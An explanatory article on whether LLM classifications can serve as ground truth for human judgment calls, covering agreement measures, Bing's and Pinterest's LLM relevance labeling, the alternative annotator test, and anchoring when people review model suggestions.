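# LLM Classifications as Ground Truth for Human Judgment Calls

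## Judgment calls, reference labels and measures of agreement

Engineers rate faults as severe or minor, moderators decide whether posts break the rules, and nurses decide how soon patients must see a doctor. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now make the same kinds of classification from the same written evidence, and organizations increasingly use them to do so. To check whether these classifications are any good, someone must compare each one with a reference label, the classification that counts as correct when a person or a system is scored. In machine learning, the reference label is usually called ground truth.

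Reference labels have four main uses. The first is training classifiers. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the example of a hiring tool trained on records of candidates' education and experience, each labeled "good candidate" or "not a good candidate". Second, developers score a classifier by how often it reproduces such labels, normally on cases outside the training data. Third, managers score staff, such as moderators or nurses, by how often their decisions match the reference labels. Fourth, companies count mismatches with reference labels to calculate the error rates they report to regulators and the public. A wrong label does harm in all four uses, and the harm is hard to notice because a classifier that learns the mistake is scored as correct when it repeats it.

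Formal definitions of ground truth do not guarantee that it is true. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines it as the value attached to a labeled item and notes that this value need not match the real world. Another ISO/IEC definition, given in AKIT's *ground truth* entry in an Estonian terminology database, describes annotations that are "taken to be correct" but can be refined when new information arrives. In earth science, where researchers check satellite readings against readings from the ground, CEOS's *Ground Truth* describes ground truth as another measurement that is not necessarily more accurate than the satellite's.

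### Questions of fact and judgment calls

Some labels come close to plain fact. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses a person's height as an example. Even here, somebody has to decide whether hair and shoes count. Once that is settled, each reading equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. Averaging does not remove errors that all go in the same direction, such as those on dating sites, where men and women both overstate their height, men by more.

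People cannot observe socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness, so they infer them from things they can observe, such as income or test scores. Every inference rests on assumptions that others might reject.

A judgment call is a classification that competent experts can reasonably make differently from the same evidence. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, the education researchers Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) distinguish judgment calls from other labels by how much interpretation they need. Anyone with the recording can settle whether a tutor mentioned the student's name, but two good teachers may disagree about whether the student's ten-second pause was deep thought or distraction, without either being mistaken. The difference is one of degree, and many real tasks involve both kinds of label.

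Some items may not have a single right label, but evaluators tend to ignore this possibility. They usually collect several human ratings per item, merge them into one label, and choose the automated judge that agrees most with those labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) reports that this routine sometimes picked a judge that performed as much as 34 percent worse than the one an alternative method selected.

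An imaginary manufacturer has 10,000 fault reports, each a short text by a technician. The company's engineers read every report and rated the fault's severity as high or low. Later, the company had an LLM rate the same reports on the same scale. Its database now has two columns of ratings but no column of correct answers. Whether a pump leaked is a question of fact, but rating the leak's severity depends on what else might fail and how much risk the rater finds tolerable, and engineers differ on such ratings.

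### What makes a label right

Where the two columns differ, which one is right depends on which of three possible sources gives the label its authority.

Sometimes the right answer is whatever an appointed person decides under a rule. For example, a platform writes a harassment policy and appoints people to apply it. There may be no further fact about whether a post breaks the policy beyond a sound reading of it. The people applying it can still make mistakes, such as overlooking a clause or misreading the post, which is why appeals exist. Medicine also relies on appointed standards more than one might expect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, defines a reference standard in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition.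 The FDA leaves the choice of method to opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators.

A later outcome can also determine whether a label is right, such as whether a pump fails within the year or a biopsy finds cancer. But outcomes arrive late and cost money, and the recorded outcome is often a proxy for the one that matters. For example, COMPAS, a tool in the US justice system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that led to no arrest.

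Finally, the authority may be the person whose need is being judged, such as the patient in pain or the user who received the abuse. This source is the easiest to leave out because other people's records are much easier to get. US health systems use models to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, defined as those with the greatest needs, and many of these models measure need by the cost of care. But patients with poor access to care cost less than equally ill patients with better access. Jacobs and Wallach describe an analysis of one such model by Obermeyer and colleagues, in which only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. Even if the cost label was a perfectly accurate record of spending, it was the wrong measure of need.

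These authorities can conflict. An engineer who follows the severity manual exactly may give a "low" rating to a fault that later wrecks the machine, so the rating is correct under the manual but wrong judged by the outcome. If a company scores its engineers or its LLM without first deciding which authority it means, nobody can interpret the score.

### The usual measures

This paragraph assumes that the reference labels are sound. The FDA's guidance has a worked example with 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition.

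| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 44 | 1 | 45 |
| Test negative | 7 | 168 | 175 |
| Total | 51 | 169 | 220 |

There are 44 true positives (TP), 1 false positive (FP), 7 false negatives (FN) and 168 true negatives (TN). For fault reports, "positive" means "high severity". Four common measures are calculated from these counts.

| Measure | What it is | Formula | Here |
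|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases classified correctly | (TP + TN) / all | 212/220 = 96.4% |
| Sensitivity | Share of real positives that the test finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 44/51 = 86.3% |
| Specificity | Share of real negatives that the test clears | TN / (TN + FP) | 168/169 = 99.4% |
| F1 | Balance of sensitivity and precision, the share of positive results that are correct | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 88/96 = 0.92 |

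Accuracy can make a poor classifier look good when positives are rare. If one case in fifty is positive, a classifier that always answers "negative" is 98 percent accurate but finds none of the positive cases. F1 avoids this particular problem because it leaves out true negatives.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. Two raters who both say "negative" most of the time will often agree even if neither looks at the evidence. To find out how often, multiply each row total by each column total and divide by 220:

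| Expected by chance | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 10.4 | 34.6 |
| Test negative | 40.6 | 134.4 |

Chance would produce agreement on 10.4 + 134.4 cases, or 65.8 percent. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement: (0.964 − 0.658) / (1 − 0.658) = 0.89. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Thomas and colleagues describe a convention that calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". These thresholds are rules of thumb, and one protocol for observing student engagement certifies observers who reach a kappa of 0.6, because engagement is hard to define precisely.

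Any single summary figure can hide the difference that matters most. The FDA compares two tests, A and B, on 572 people, each against the same kind of comparison method. (F1 and kappa here follow from the FDA's counts.)

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 40 | 40 |
| Test positive, comparison negative | 1 | 19 |
| Test negative, comparison positive | 19 | 1 |
| Both negative | 512 | 512 |
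| Overall agreement | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Share of comparison positives found | 67.8% | 97.6% |

The tests score the same on three of the four measures. Yet if the comparison is right, a company that used test A on its faults would miss about a third of the severe ones, while with test B it would miss almost none and get 19 false alarms. The FDA discourages using overall agreement or kappa on its own for this reason.

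### Agreement is not correctness

The FDA also says that when a test is compared with something less than a reference standard, the results should be called "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity", even though the arithmetic is the same. The 220 people show why the names matter. When a second, imperfect test replaces the reference standard, the two tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9 percent. Treating the comparison test as the truth would count the other nine results as errors by the new test, whichever test was wrong. The last two columns below show the real condition, which would be missing in practice.

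| New test | Comparison test | People | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| + | − | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| − | + | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| − | − | 171 | 6 | 165 |

In eight of the nine disagreements, the new test was right and the comparison test was wrong. The 211 agreements include seven people whom both tests got wrong. These are shared errors, which count as agreement because both parties make the same mistake on the same case. The new test made eight real errors in all, and scoring it against the comparison test exposes only one of them. It is the better test, since the comparison test made fifteen errors, but a reader couldn't tell that from the first three columns. Disagreement might mean that the new test is better or worse than the comparison test, and the FDA says there is "no statistical solution" to determining which.

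Agreement also depends on the mix of cases. If this example had four times as many healthy people and both tests stayed the same, overall agreement would rise to 97.5 percent, while positive percent agreement would drop from 90.9 to 76.8 percent. An agreement figure from one factory may therefore not hold in another that has fewer severe faults.

People can share errors just as tests can. Thomas and colleagues observe that if a codebook equates student engagement with raising hands, annotators can reach high agreement and all miss the student who is quietly absorbed. Similarly, Jacobs and Wallach write that a new measure that correlates with an old, poorly validated one gives "a false sense of security". So if the LLM in the fault example matched the engineers on nearly every report, the company would know that the two sets of labels were similar, but not whether either was right.

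### How human labels come about

Human labels needed this kind of scrutiny long before LLMs. Dataset creators write instructions and recruit annotators, two or more annotators label each item, and a vote, an average or a senior colleague's decision (adjudication) settles any differences. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) treat the guidelines and the aggregation procedure as measuring instruments, which need validation like any other. They add that a set of labels can be in common use without anyone having validated it.

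In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 students mark whether each sentence from TED talks expressed an emotion, a judgment of people or an appreciation of things. One senior researcher labeled 440 sentences as the gold set, a small collection of cases labeled by the most authoritative source available. For "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student chose appreciation and another chose judgment. Students could answer "Uncertain", but the instructions asked them to do so only if necessary, since uncertain labels are of little use for training a model. The data therefore probably omit some of the students' doubt, which might have revealed something about the sentences.

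On the entertainment talks, the students agreed with one another about as well as on any topic, but their agreement with the senior researcher was about as low as on any. The more natural explanation is that the students shared a mistake, but the senior researcher, who was the only source of the gold labels, may have been wrong instead. Agreement scores cannot rule this out.

Studies of LLMs as evaluators had the same problem. Early ones relied on correlation with human ratings of generated text as their main evidence. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that those ratings were already a weak standard, because researchers had collected them for two decades with vague instructions and no common definitions.

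The same applies beyond students and crowdworkers. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, spent eleven months in the radiology department of a large US hospital while its managers, most of them practicing radiologists, evaluated five AI tools. The tools were image classifiers, not LLMs. The developers had made the reference labels differently for each tool, and the hospital made new ones for its own pilot studies.

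| Tool | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Brain tumor outline | Drawn by one of four experts, then revised and approved by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Mammogram | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist |
| Chest X-ray | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
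| Breast ultrasound | Pathology, or a physician's diagnosis at one year | Mostly one radiologist |

All five tools had impressive published scores but disappointed in the pilots. The managers first suspected the tools, then began to examine the labels, including their own. They found that the readers who labeled mammograms had deliberately not looked at patients' earlier images, which would be malpractice in routine care. The managers also argued over where a tumor's edge lay and found that each of them would have drawn it differently. "Is the radiologist right? We don't know!" one manager said. Often nobody finds out whether a diagnosis was right, since a patient who does not come back may have recovered because of it or in spite of it.

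Lebovitz and colleagues studied a single hospital, so their study cannot show how common such problems are. When a tool does poorly in a pilot and the labels it is judged against are also weak, it is unclear how much of the poor result is due to the tool. Three of the five tools moved forward anyway. One manager's reason for moving forward with the brain tumor tool was that the existing way of measuring tumors was "horrible", so almost anything would be an improvement.

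## How a model's classifications come to replace human labels

Human labels are often unreliable, slow to collect, and expensive, so organizations have good reasons to try a model instead. The model's labels usually become the reference through several small decisions, each easy to defend, rather than through a single decision to treat them as correct.

### From pilot to shared column

The sequence starts with a pilot, in which the imaginary manufacturer gives its LLM some fault reports that engineers have already rated and counts how often the ratings match. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, ran a similar pilot for its search results, which its labelers rate for relevance on a five-level scale. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a language model on about 2.6 million human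 ratings and then compared the model's ratings with people's.

The pilot measures how often the model agrees with people. Pinterest's model gave exactly the same rating as people 73.7 percent of the time and came within one level 91.7 percent of the time. There is no natural threshold for how much agreement is enough. The team also checked whether the model's ratings ranked search queries by how well they were served in the same order as people's ratings did. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the result was 0.65 for the United States but only 0.48 for France and 0.47 for Germany. The team judged the model suitable for all three countries, partly because its average error was small.

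Model labels then replace human ones because they are cheaper and faster. Pinterest's model rates 150,000 results in half an hour on a single graphics processor. The low cost let the company sample more queries and choose them more carefully, which reduced the smallest change an experiment could reliably detect from 1.3–1.5 percent to 0.25 percent or less. However, a bigger sample does not remove a systematic error, such as overrating one kind of result. Pinterest still uses human labels for experiments that change the ranking model, and Wang and colleagues explain in a footnote that this is to avoid potential bias.

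After the switch, human labeling starts to look like a redundant expense, so people label fewer cases. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers recheck 1,000 reports a month and agree with the model on 85 percent. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way. If they recheck only 100, the margin is about 7 points, and the company could easily miss a rise in disagreement from 15 to 20 percent.

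The last step is the loss of provenance, the record of who or what produced a label, when, and what they had seen. The manufacturer's database keeps the two sets of ratings apart, but a new reporting tool has only one severity field, so someone fills it with the engineer's rating where there is one and the model's rating everywhere else. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 labels come from engineers and 7,000 from the model, and that the model agrees with engineers 80 percent of the time. An analyst who runs the same model again and compares its ratings with the severity field will find 94 percent agreement, because the model reproduces its own 7,000 labels. The analyst couldn't learn this from the field, which doesn't show where each rating came from.

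Companies have published much more about pilots, agreement figures and switches than about shrinking samples and merged columns. They have little reason to write about the last two, so it is hard to know how common those practices are.

Model labels can become reference labels in other ways. Staff may approve a model's suggestions, which the database then stores as human labels, even though seeing a suggestion can bias the reviewer toward it (anchoring). Incident software may fill in a severity field automatically, and the value stays unless someone changes it. Evaluators who have no human labels may use the majority answer of several models as their benchmark.

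### The case of Microsoft Bing

The best-documented replacement happened at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing needs relevance labels, which record whether a result is useful for a given search, to train its ranking system and to measure its quality. For years it bought most of them from crowd workers. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, report that Bing has used LLMs, together with expert human labelers, for most of its offline metrics since late 2022. (Offline metrics score a search engine on stored queries and results instead of live traffic.)

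Microsoft chose its model using a gold set of judgments from people who had done the searches themselves, rather than by how well it matched the crowd workers. Some of these searchers were employees and contractors doing their normal work, and others were members of the public who sent feedback. They tagged results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time of the search, while viewing the whole results page. If a searcher preferred one result to another, the two form a preference pair, and a labeling method gets the pair right when it scores the preferred result higher. At the time of the published comparison, the gold set had about 2.5 million pairs, in about ten languages and from about fifty countries.

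Microsoft then scored its human labelers and GPT-4 against these pairs. Typical crowd workers are the baseline in each column.

| Labelers | Accuracy | Time to get labels | Throughput | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | +24% | Hours to days | 1/100 | 8 times |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | Hours to days | 1/15 | 5 times |
| Typical crowd workers | Baseline | Hours | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | Minutes to hours | 10 times | 1/20 |

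The employees were mainly scientists and engineers who worked on search metrics. GPT-4 predicted searchers' preferences slightly better than the employees did, at 1/160 of the cost. When Microsoft retrained parts of its ranking system on the model's labels and changed nothing else, it got about six months' worth of improvement in one step.

These results are dated because GPT-4 is several generations old and the costs reflect Microsoft's contracts and training at the time. Microsoft published only relative accuracy, so outsiders cannot tell how often GPT-4 was right. The gold set includes descriptions of what each searcher wanted. Everyday queries lack these descriptions, and Microsoft's Thomas and colleagues expect the labels to be less accurate without them.

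The study also came with no reusable software, so outsiders could not simply rerun the system. In response, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), including one of the Bing researchers, built a tool called UMBRELA.

### How much the wording of a prompt matters

The Bing researchers also tested GPT-4 on 3,000 query-document pairs from the public data of TREC, a series of search evaluations organized by the US standards agency NIST. Trained assessors had labeled the pairs for topics they had written themselves. According to *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments* (2024), academics regard TREC's human labels as the gold standard, though researchers dispute whether TREC itself should now use model labels.

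The team wrote 42 paraphrases of one prompt and measured how well the resulting labels agreed with the assessors'. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. The original wording scored 0.64, and a plainer rewording of the same three-point scale scored 0.72. The researchers could see nothing in the wording that explained why some versions did better than others. For comparison, kappa between two groups of trained human assessors in an earlier TREC study was 0.52.

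Larger changes to the prompt mattered even more. Across 32 prompt designs, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Asking the model to score topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall label raised kappa by 0.21 on average. Asking it to simulate several judges lowered kappa by 0.13, and telling it that it was a search quality rater lowered kappa by 0.04. The researchers had expected both of these changes to help.

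A pilot that tries one prompt therefore gives only one of a wide range of possible figures. Choosing the best of several prompts is fairly safe. The team split the documents in half at random 1,000 times, and in 989 of the splits the paraphrase that did best on one half also beat the original prompt on the other. But if a company tunes its prompt to match careless labels, the model will reproduce the mistakes in those labels more closely.

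Models also err in different directions. With the best of the 32 designs, GPT-4 called 44 percent of the TREC documents irrelevant, compared with 33 percent for the assessors. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues tested several models on short passages and found that the models called more passages relevant than human judges did, even though some of them agreed with people about as well as people agree with one another. A company can't assume that a new model or a new kind of document will bring the same errors.

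### How Bing monitors its labels

Every week, Microsoft gets trained assessors to relabel a sample of the model's recent labels, drawn from different categories of search. A metrics team investigates any change in how often the assessors and the model disagree or in what they disagree about. Large changes are rare, and the team sides with the model about as often as with the assessors. The model also relabels a fixed set of queries every day. These labels should stay the same, so a change points to a fault or an unintended alteration in the labeling system.

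The fixed set can reveal a broken prompt within a day, but it cannot show whether the labels were right to begin with, and it contains no new kinds of search. The weekly sample contains new searches, but it will miss an error that has been there from the start, because such an error leaves the rate of disagreement unchanged. The sample also works better if the assessors have not seen the model's answer, and the Bing paper does not report whether they have.

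As models improved, they scored so well on the existing gold set that it no longer separated good prompts from better ones. In the conference talk *Using Language Models for Relevance Labelling*, Thomas (2023) named this as one of the problems the team was working on. Bing has since built harder gold sets that require finer distinctions. Even with cheap model labels, Microsoft still had to collect human labels, and these had to be better than before.

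Microsoft's researchers have continued to study the weaknesses of LLM labeling. In *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling*, Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2026) examine how easily models can be misled into accepting irrelevant passages and whether model labeling favors some search systems.

### Why the source of the gold set matters

Bing could show that GPT-4 was better than its human labelers, but a company that only compares a model with its earlier labelers cannot show this, no matter how closely they agree.

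Suppose that, by some independent standard, the engineers rated 8,000 of the 10,000 fault reports correctly, and that the model agrees with them on 8,000. The model could be right on as few as 6,000 reports or as many as 10,000, depending on how many of the disagreements fall on the engineers' mistakes. A model that agreed with the engineers on every report would be right on exactly 8,000, so it would be less accurate than the best possible model with 80 percent agreement.

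Bing avoided this problem by judging employees, crowd workers and GPT-4 against the preferences of searchers, who were not among the labelers. When GPT-4 and an employee disagreed, the searchers' preferences could therefore favor either one.

A misleading caption or an unreliable page can sway the searchers, as the Bing researchers acknowledge. Bing's situation is also unusually favorable, because the model had learned from web text before labeling it, and every query came from a person who knew what they wanted. A fault report has no equivalent of the searcher, so the manufacturer would have to wait to see which machines failed, or appoint engineers and treat their careful ratings as the standard.

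Search companies have since used several kinds of evidence to justify model labels. *Scaling Search Relevance* (Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) explains that Apple's App Store had too few human relevance ratings. Apple trained a small in-house model on the ratings it had. On ratings held back from training, the model reached an F1 of 0.80, while a model ten times larger without this training reached 0.38. Apple then used the trained model to produce millions of labels, which it added to the training data for its search ranking.

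An F1 of 0.80 measures only agreement with earlier labelers. Apple also tested the new ranking on a separate set of human ratings, where the score for the top result rose only slightly, from 0.867 to 0.868. In a live test on worldwide traffic, the share of searches that led to a download rose by 0.24 percent. People download apps for many reasons, so downloads don't prove that each label was right. But downloads come from users, so the increase could not have come merely from agreement among the model's own outputs.

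*CASTLE* (2026), which describes a search system for property listings, relies more on agreement with human raters. Its model labels matched theirs on 92 percent of a random sample. Yet when GPT and people each scored the system's accuracy, their scores differed by about 6 to 8 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to models favoring text like their own. Dropbox also starts with a small set of human labels. Its *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance* describes how the company uses LLMs to turn this set into a much larger one for training its workplace search tool.

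### The alternative annotator test

Most organizations have only several people who label the same cases and sometimes disagree, with no equivalent of Bing's searchers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether a model can replace such people. Nobody has established how high an F1 or a kappa must be to justify a replacement, so the test instead checks whether the model matches the rest of the group about as well as a member of the group does.

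The test has five steps.

1. At least three people and the model label the same random sample of cases. Between 50 and 100 cases are usually enough.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside. For each case, the evaluator calculates what share of the remaining people chose the same label as the model, and what share chose the same label as the person set aside.
3. The evaluator counts how often the model's share was at least as high as the person's. This proportion is ρ(model). The proportion of cases in which the person's share was at least as high as the model's is ρ(person). Ties count toward both.
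4. A statistical test (a paired t-test) checks whether ρ(model) is significantly greater than ρ(person) − ε. The margin ε gives the model credit for being cheaper and easier to use than a person. The suggested values are 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled annotators such as students, and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
5. The evaluator repeats this for every person and applies a stricter threshold to allow for running several tests. The share of people against whom the model succeeds is its winning rate. The model passes if the winning rate is at least 0.5.

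Suppose that three of the manufacturer's engineers and its LLM rate 100 fault reports as high or low severity, with these results:

| Engineer set aside | Model matches the others better | Engineer matches the others better | Tie | ρ(model) | ρ(person) | p-value at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 15 | 77 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.004 |
| B | 8 | 15 | 77 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.004 |
| C | 2 | 15 | 83 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

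The model succeeds against A and B. It would also succeed against C at the usual threshold of 0.05, but the correction for multiple tests lowers the threshold for C to about 0.027. The winning rate is two out of three, so the model passes.

Yet the model did worse than all three engineers. Because there are only two possible ratings, an engineer matches the other two better than the model does only when all three engineers agree and the model differs, which happened on 15 of the 100 reports. The model passes because the margin for experts is generous. With the crowd-worker margin of 0.1, it would fail against all three engineers.

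The model thus gets the most leeway where the human labels carry the most authority, because experts cost more and replacing them saves more. That may be sensible for a large research dataset, but a missed severe fault can cost far more than an engineer's time. Calderon and colleagues allow other margins if the evaluator can justify them, and they list the consequences of mistakes as a consideration. The choice of margin can decide the result. In their experiments, nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset when the margin, ε, was below 0.05, and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3.

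They tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. With basic prompts, there were two datasets on which no model passed and several on which most did. The results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed on questions about color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. So passing on one question doesn't mean a model will pass on another, even about the same image.

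Newer models still often fail the test. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *AltRA-Test* for datasets in which different people label different cases. Their version replaces one person's label on each case with the model's and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a set margin. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3, on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35 percent of the 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 47 percent when each model used its best prompting method. No model passed on a dataset of hate speech ratings.

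### What a pass justifies

Some evidence suggests that passing Omar and colleagues' test reflects accuracy. One of the 20 datasets consists of small photographs of things like animals and vehicles, with separate labels that can serve as correct answers. People were right 94 percent of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that did at least as well passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But what a photograph shows is close to a question of fact, and people rarely get it wrong, so the result is weaker evidence about judgment calls, on which a whole group of experts may share a mistake.

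Neither version of the test can detect such a mistake. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score. If most of the engineers underrate a certain kind of leak, a model that also underrates it will score higher than one that rates it correctly.

A minority's views can disappear in the same way. Omar and colleagues tested models on a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and four passed when compared with all the raters together. When they compared the models with each demographic group separately, only one of the four passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

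A mediocre model can also look like a good replacement if the human annotators are careless or poorly qualified. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed with one another. They write that once a model passes, "researchers can confidently rely on the LLM's annotations for their work". That is too strong if the work is a judgment call and no one has checked the human annotators against anything.

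Passing the test supports using a particular model and prompt in place of another person from the same group, on cases like those in the sample. The manufacturer needs to test again if it changes the model or the prompt, or starts making a new kind of pump. Because the test treats the engineers' ratings as the standard for the model, a pass doesn't justify scoring the engineers against the model's labels.

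## What happens when people review the model's suggestions

A common safeguard is to have a person approve every model label. The manufacturer could show an engineer each fault report with the LLM's severity rating filled in and ask the engineer to confirm or change it. The database would then store the result as an engineer's rating, which is fair only if the engineer would have chosen much the same rating without seeing the model's.

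Anchoring is reviewers' tendency to favor a suggested answer, especially a plausible one. A judgment call has several plausible answers, so reviewers can accept a suggestion they would never have chosen themselves without making an obvious mistake. Medical researchers usually study a related problem, automation bias, in which people accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

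### An experiment with 410 annotators

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of suggestions in an experiment with preregistered hypotheses. The 410 crowd workers they recruited made more than 7,000 annotations. The main dataset consisted of 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators were given 20 themes, such as "Getting back to normal", and ticked every one that applied. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme normally counted if at least three ticked it.

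A control group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw GPT-4's labels. One saw them as a list of "Suggested tags", another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third received a form with the labels already highlighted.

Suggestions did not save time, although the researchers had predicted they would. Annotators in the control group averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, while those with GPT-4's suggestions averaged 66 to 79 seconds. An extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain some of the difference. People who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group, so they were probably still reading.

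Their labels were very different, however. Schroeder and colleagues calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators had also given:

| Votes needed for a label to count | Control group | Groups that saw GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Overlap rose in all three groups, including the one that knew the suggestions came from AI.

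The researchers then scored GPT-4 as a developer might. Its average F1 across the 20 themes was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of annotators who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the whole increase came from the change in the reference labels. The score for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The increase varied by theme. GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 on health education but stayed at 0.81 on hopes for life after the pandemic, where it already agreed well with people.

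The suggestions also changed what the labels appeared to show about New Yorkers. The control group found 4 excerpts in which speakers based their vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's list found 19. A health department planning a vaccination campaign might draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

Some of the 15 extra labels may be correct. People checking 20 themes can easily overlook one, and a suggestion can remind them of it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) found many such omissions in a project to label speakers' attributes from what they say. For eight of the project's nine labels, people were right more than 90 percent of the time when they applied the label, but they often missed about half of the cases that deserved it. The cases were chosen because of disagreements, so these figures probably exaggerate how much people miss in general.

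Schroeder and colleagues did not check either set of labels against experts, so nobody knows how many of the 19 were right. Even if the suggestions improved the labels overall, 0.79 would still be an inflated score for GPT-4, because annotators see the themes it suggests but not the ones it misses. Its omissions are therefore more likely to remain as errors that the annotators share.

The experiment has other limits. The participants were crowd workers, who may be easier to influence than specialists, and the researchers deliberately chose an ambiguous task. Both models are also old. A current model's suggestions would presumably be right more often, so accepting them would be more reasonable, but we can't tell from this experiment whether people would notice the remaining mistakes.

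### Why reviewers agree more with one another

Many organizations check label quality by having two people label the same cases and measuring how often they agree. If both people see the model's suggestions for those cases, they will usually agree more often, even if neither judges the cases any better.

Suppose two of the manufacturer's engineers rate 100 fault reports without help and agree on 80. Each also agrees with the LLM on 80 percent of reports. The company then shows them the LLM's ratings, and each engineer adopts the LLM's rating on a random half of the reports. Both adopt it on about 25 reports, so they agree on all of those. They still agree on 80 percent of the other 75, or 60 reports, which raises their total agreement from 80 reports to 85. If they and the LLM each rate half of the reports "high", kappa rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

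The company would see this as an improvement, even if the LLM was no more accurate than its engineers. If both engineers accepted every suggestion, kappa would be a perfect 1. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, all five annotators gave 8 percent of GPT-4's labels in the control group and 38 percent in the group with highlighted labels. Schroeder and colleagues therefore argue that researchers can treat higher agreement as a good sign only if they have reason to think the model's interpretation of the categories is better than people's.

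### Do experts resist wrong suggestions?

Experts have more knowledge to help them spot a bad suggestion. Most experiments that test whether they spot one come from medicine, where researchers can plant errors in the advice and compare the doctors' answers with a known diagnosis.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 percent. The drop was smaller among very experienced radiologists, from 82 to 46 percent. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and a real product might be wrong less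 often or in less convincing ways.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of the physicians chose to consult them, according to NEJM Clinician. The group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with deliberate errors scored 73.3 percent.

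This average includes three cases with no planted error, so the drop on the other three was probably about twice as large. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. Some of the difference may come from the loss of good advice.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) has the task closest to approving a model's labels. In the study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians accepted or rejected an LLM's recommendation for each of 21 fictional patients. They accepted 50 percent of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5 percent of the correct ones. They also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, so they seem to have had doubts that they did not always act on.

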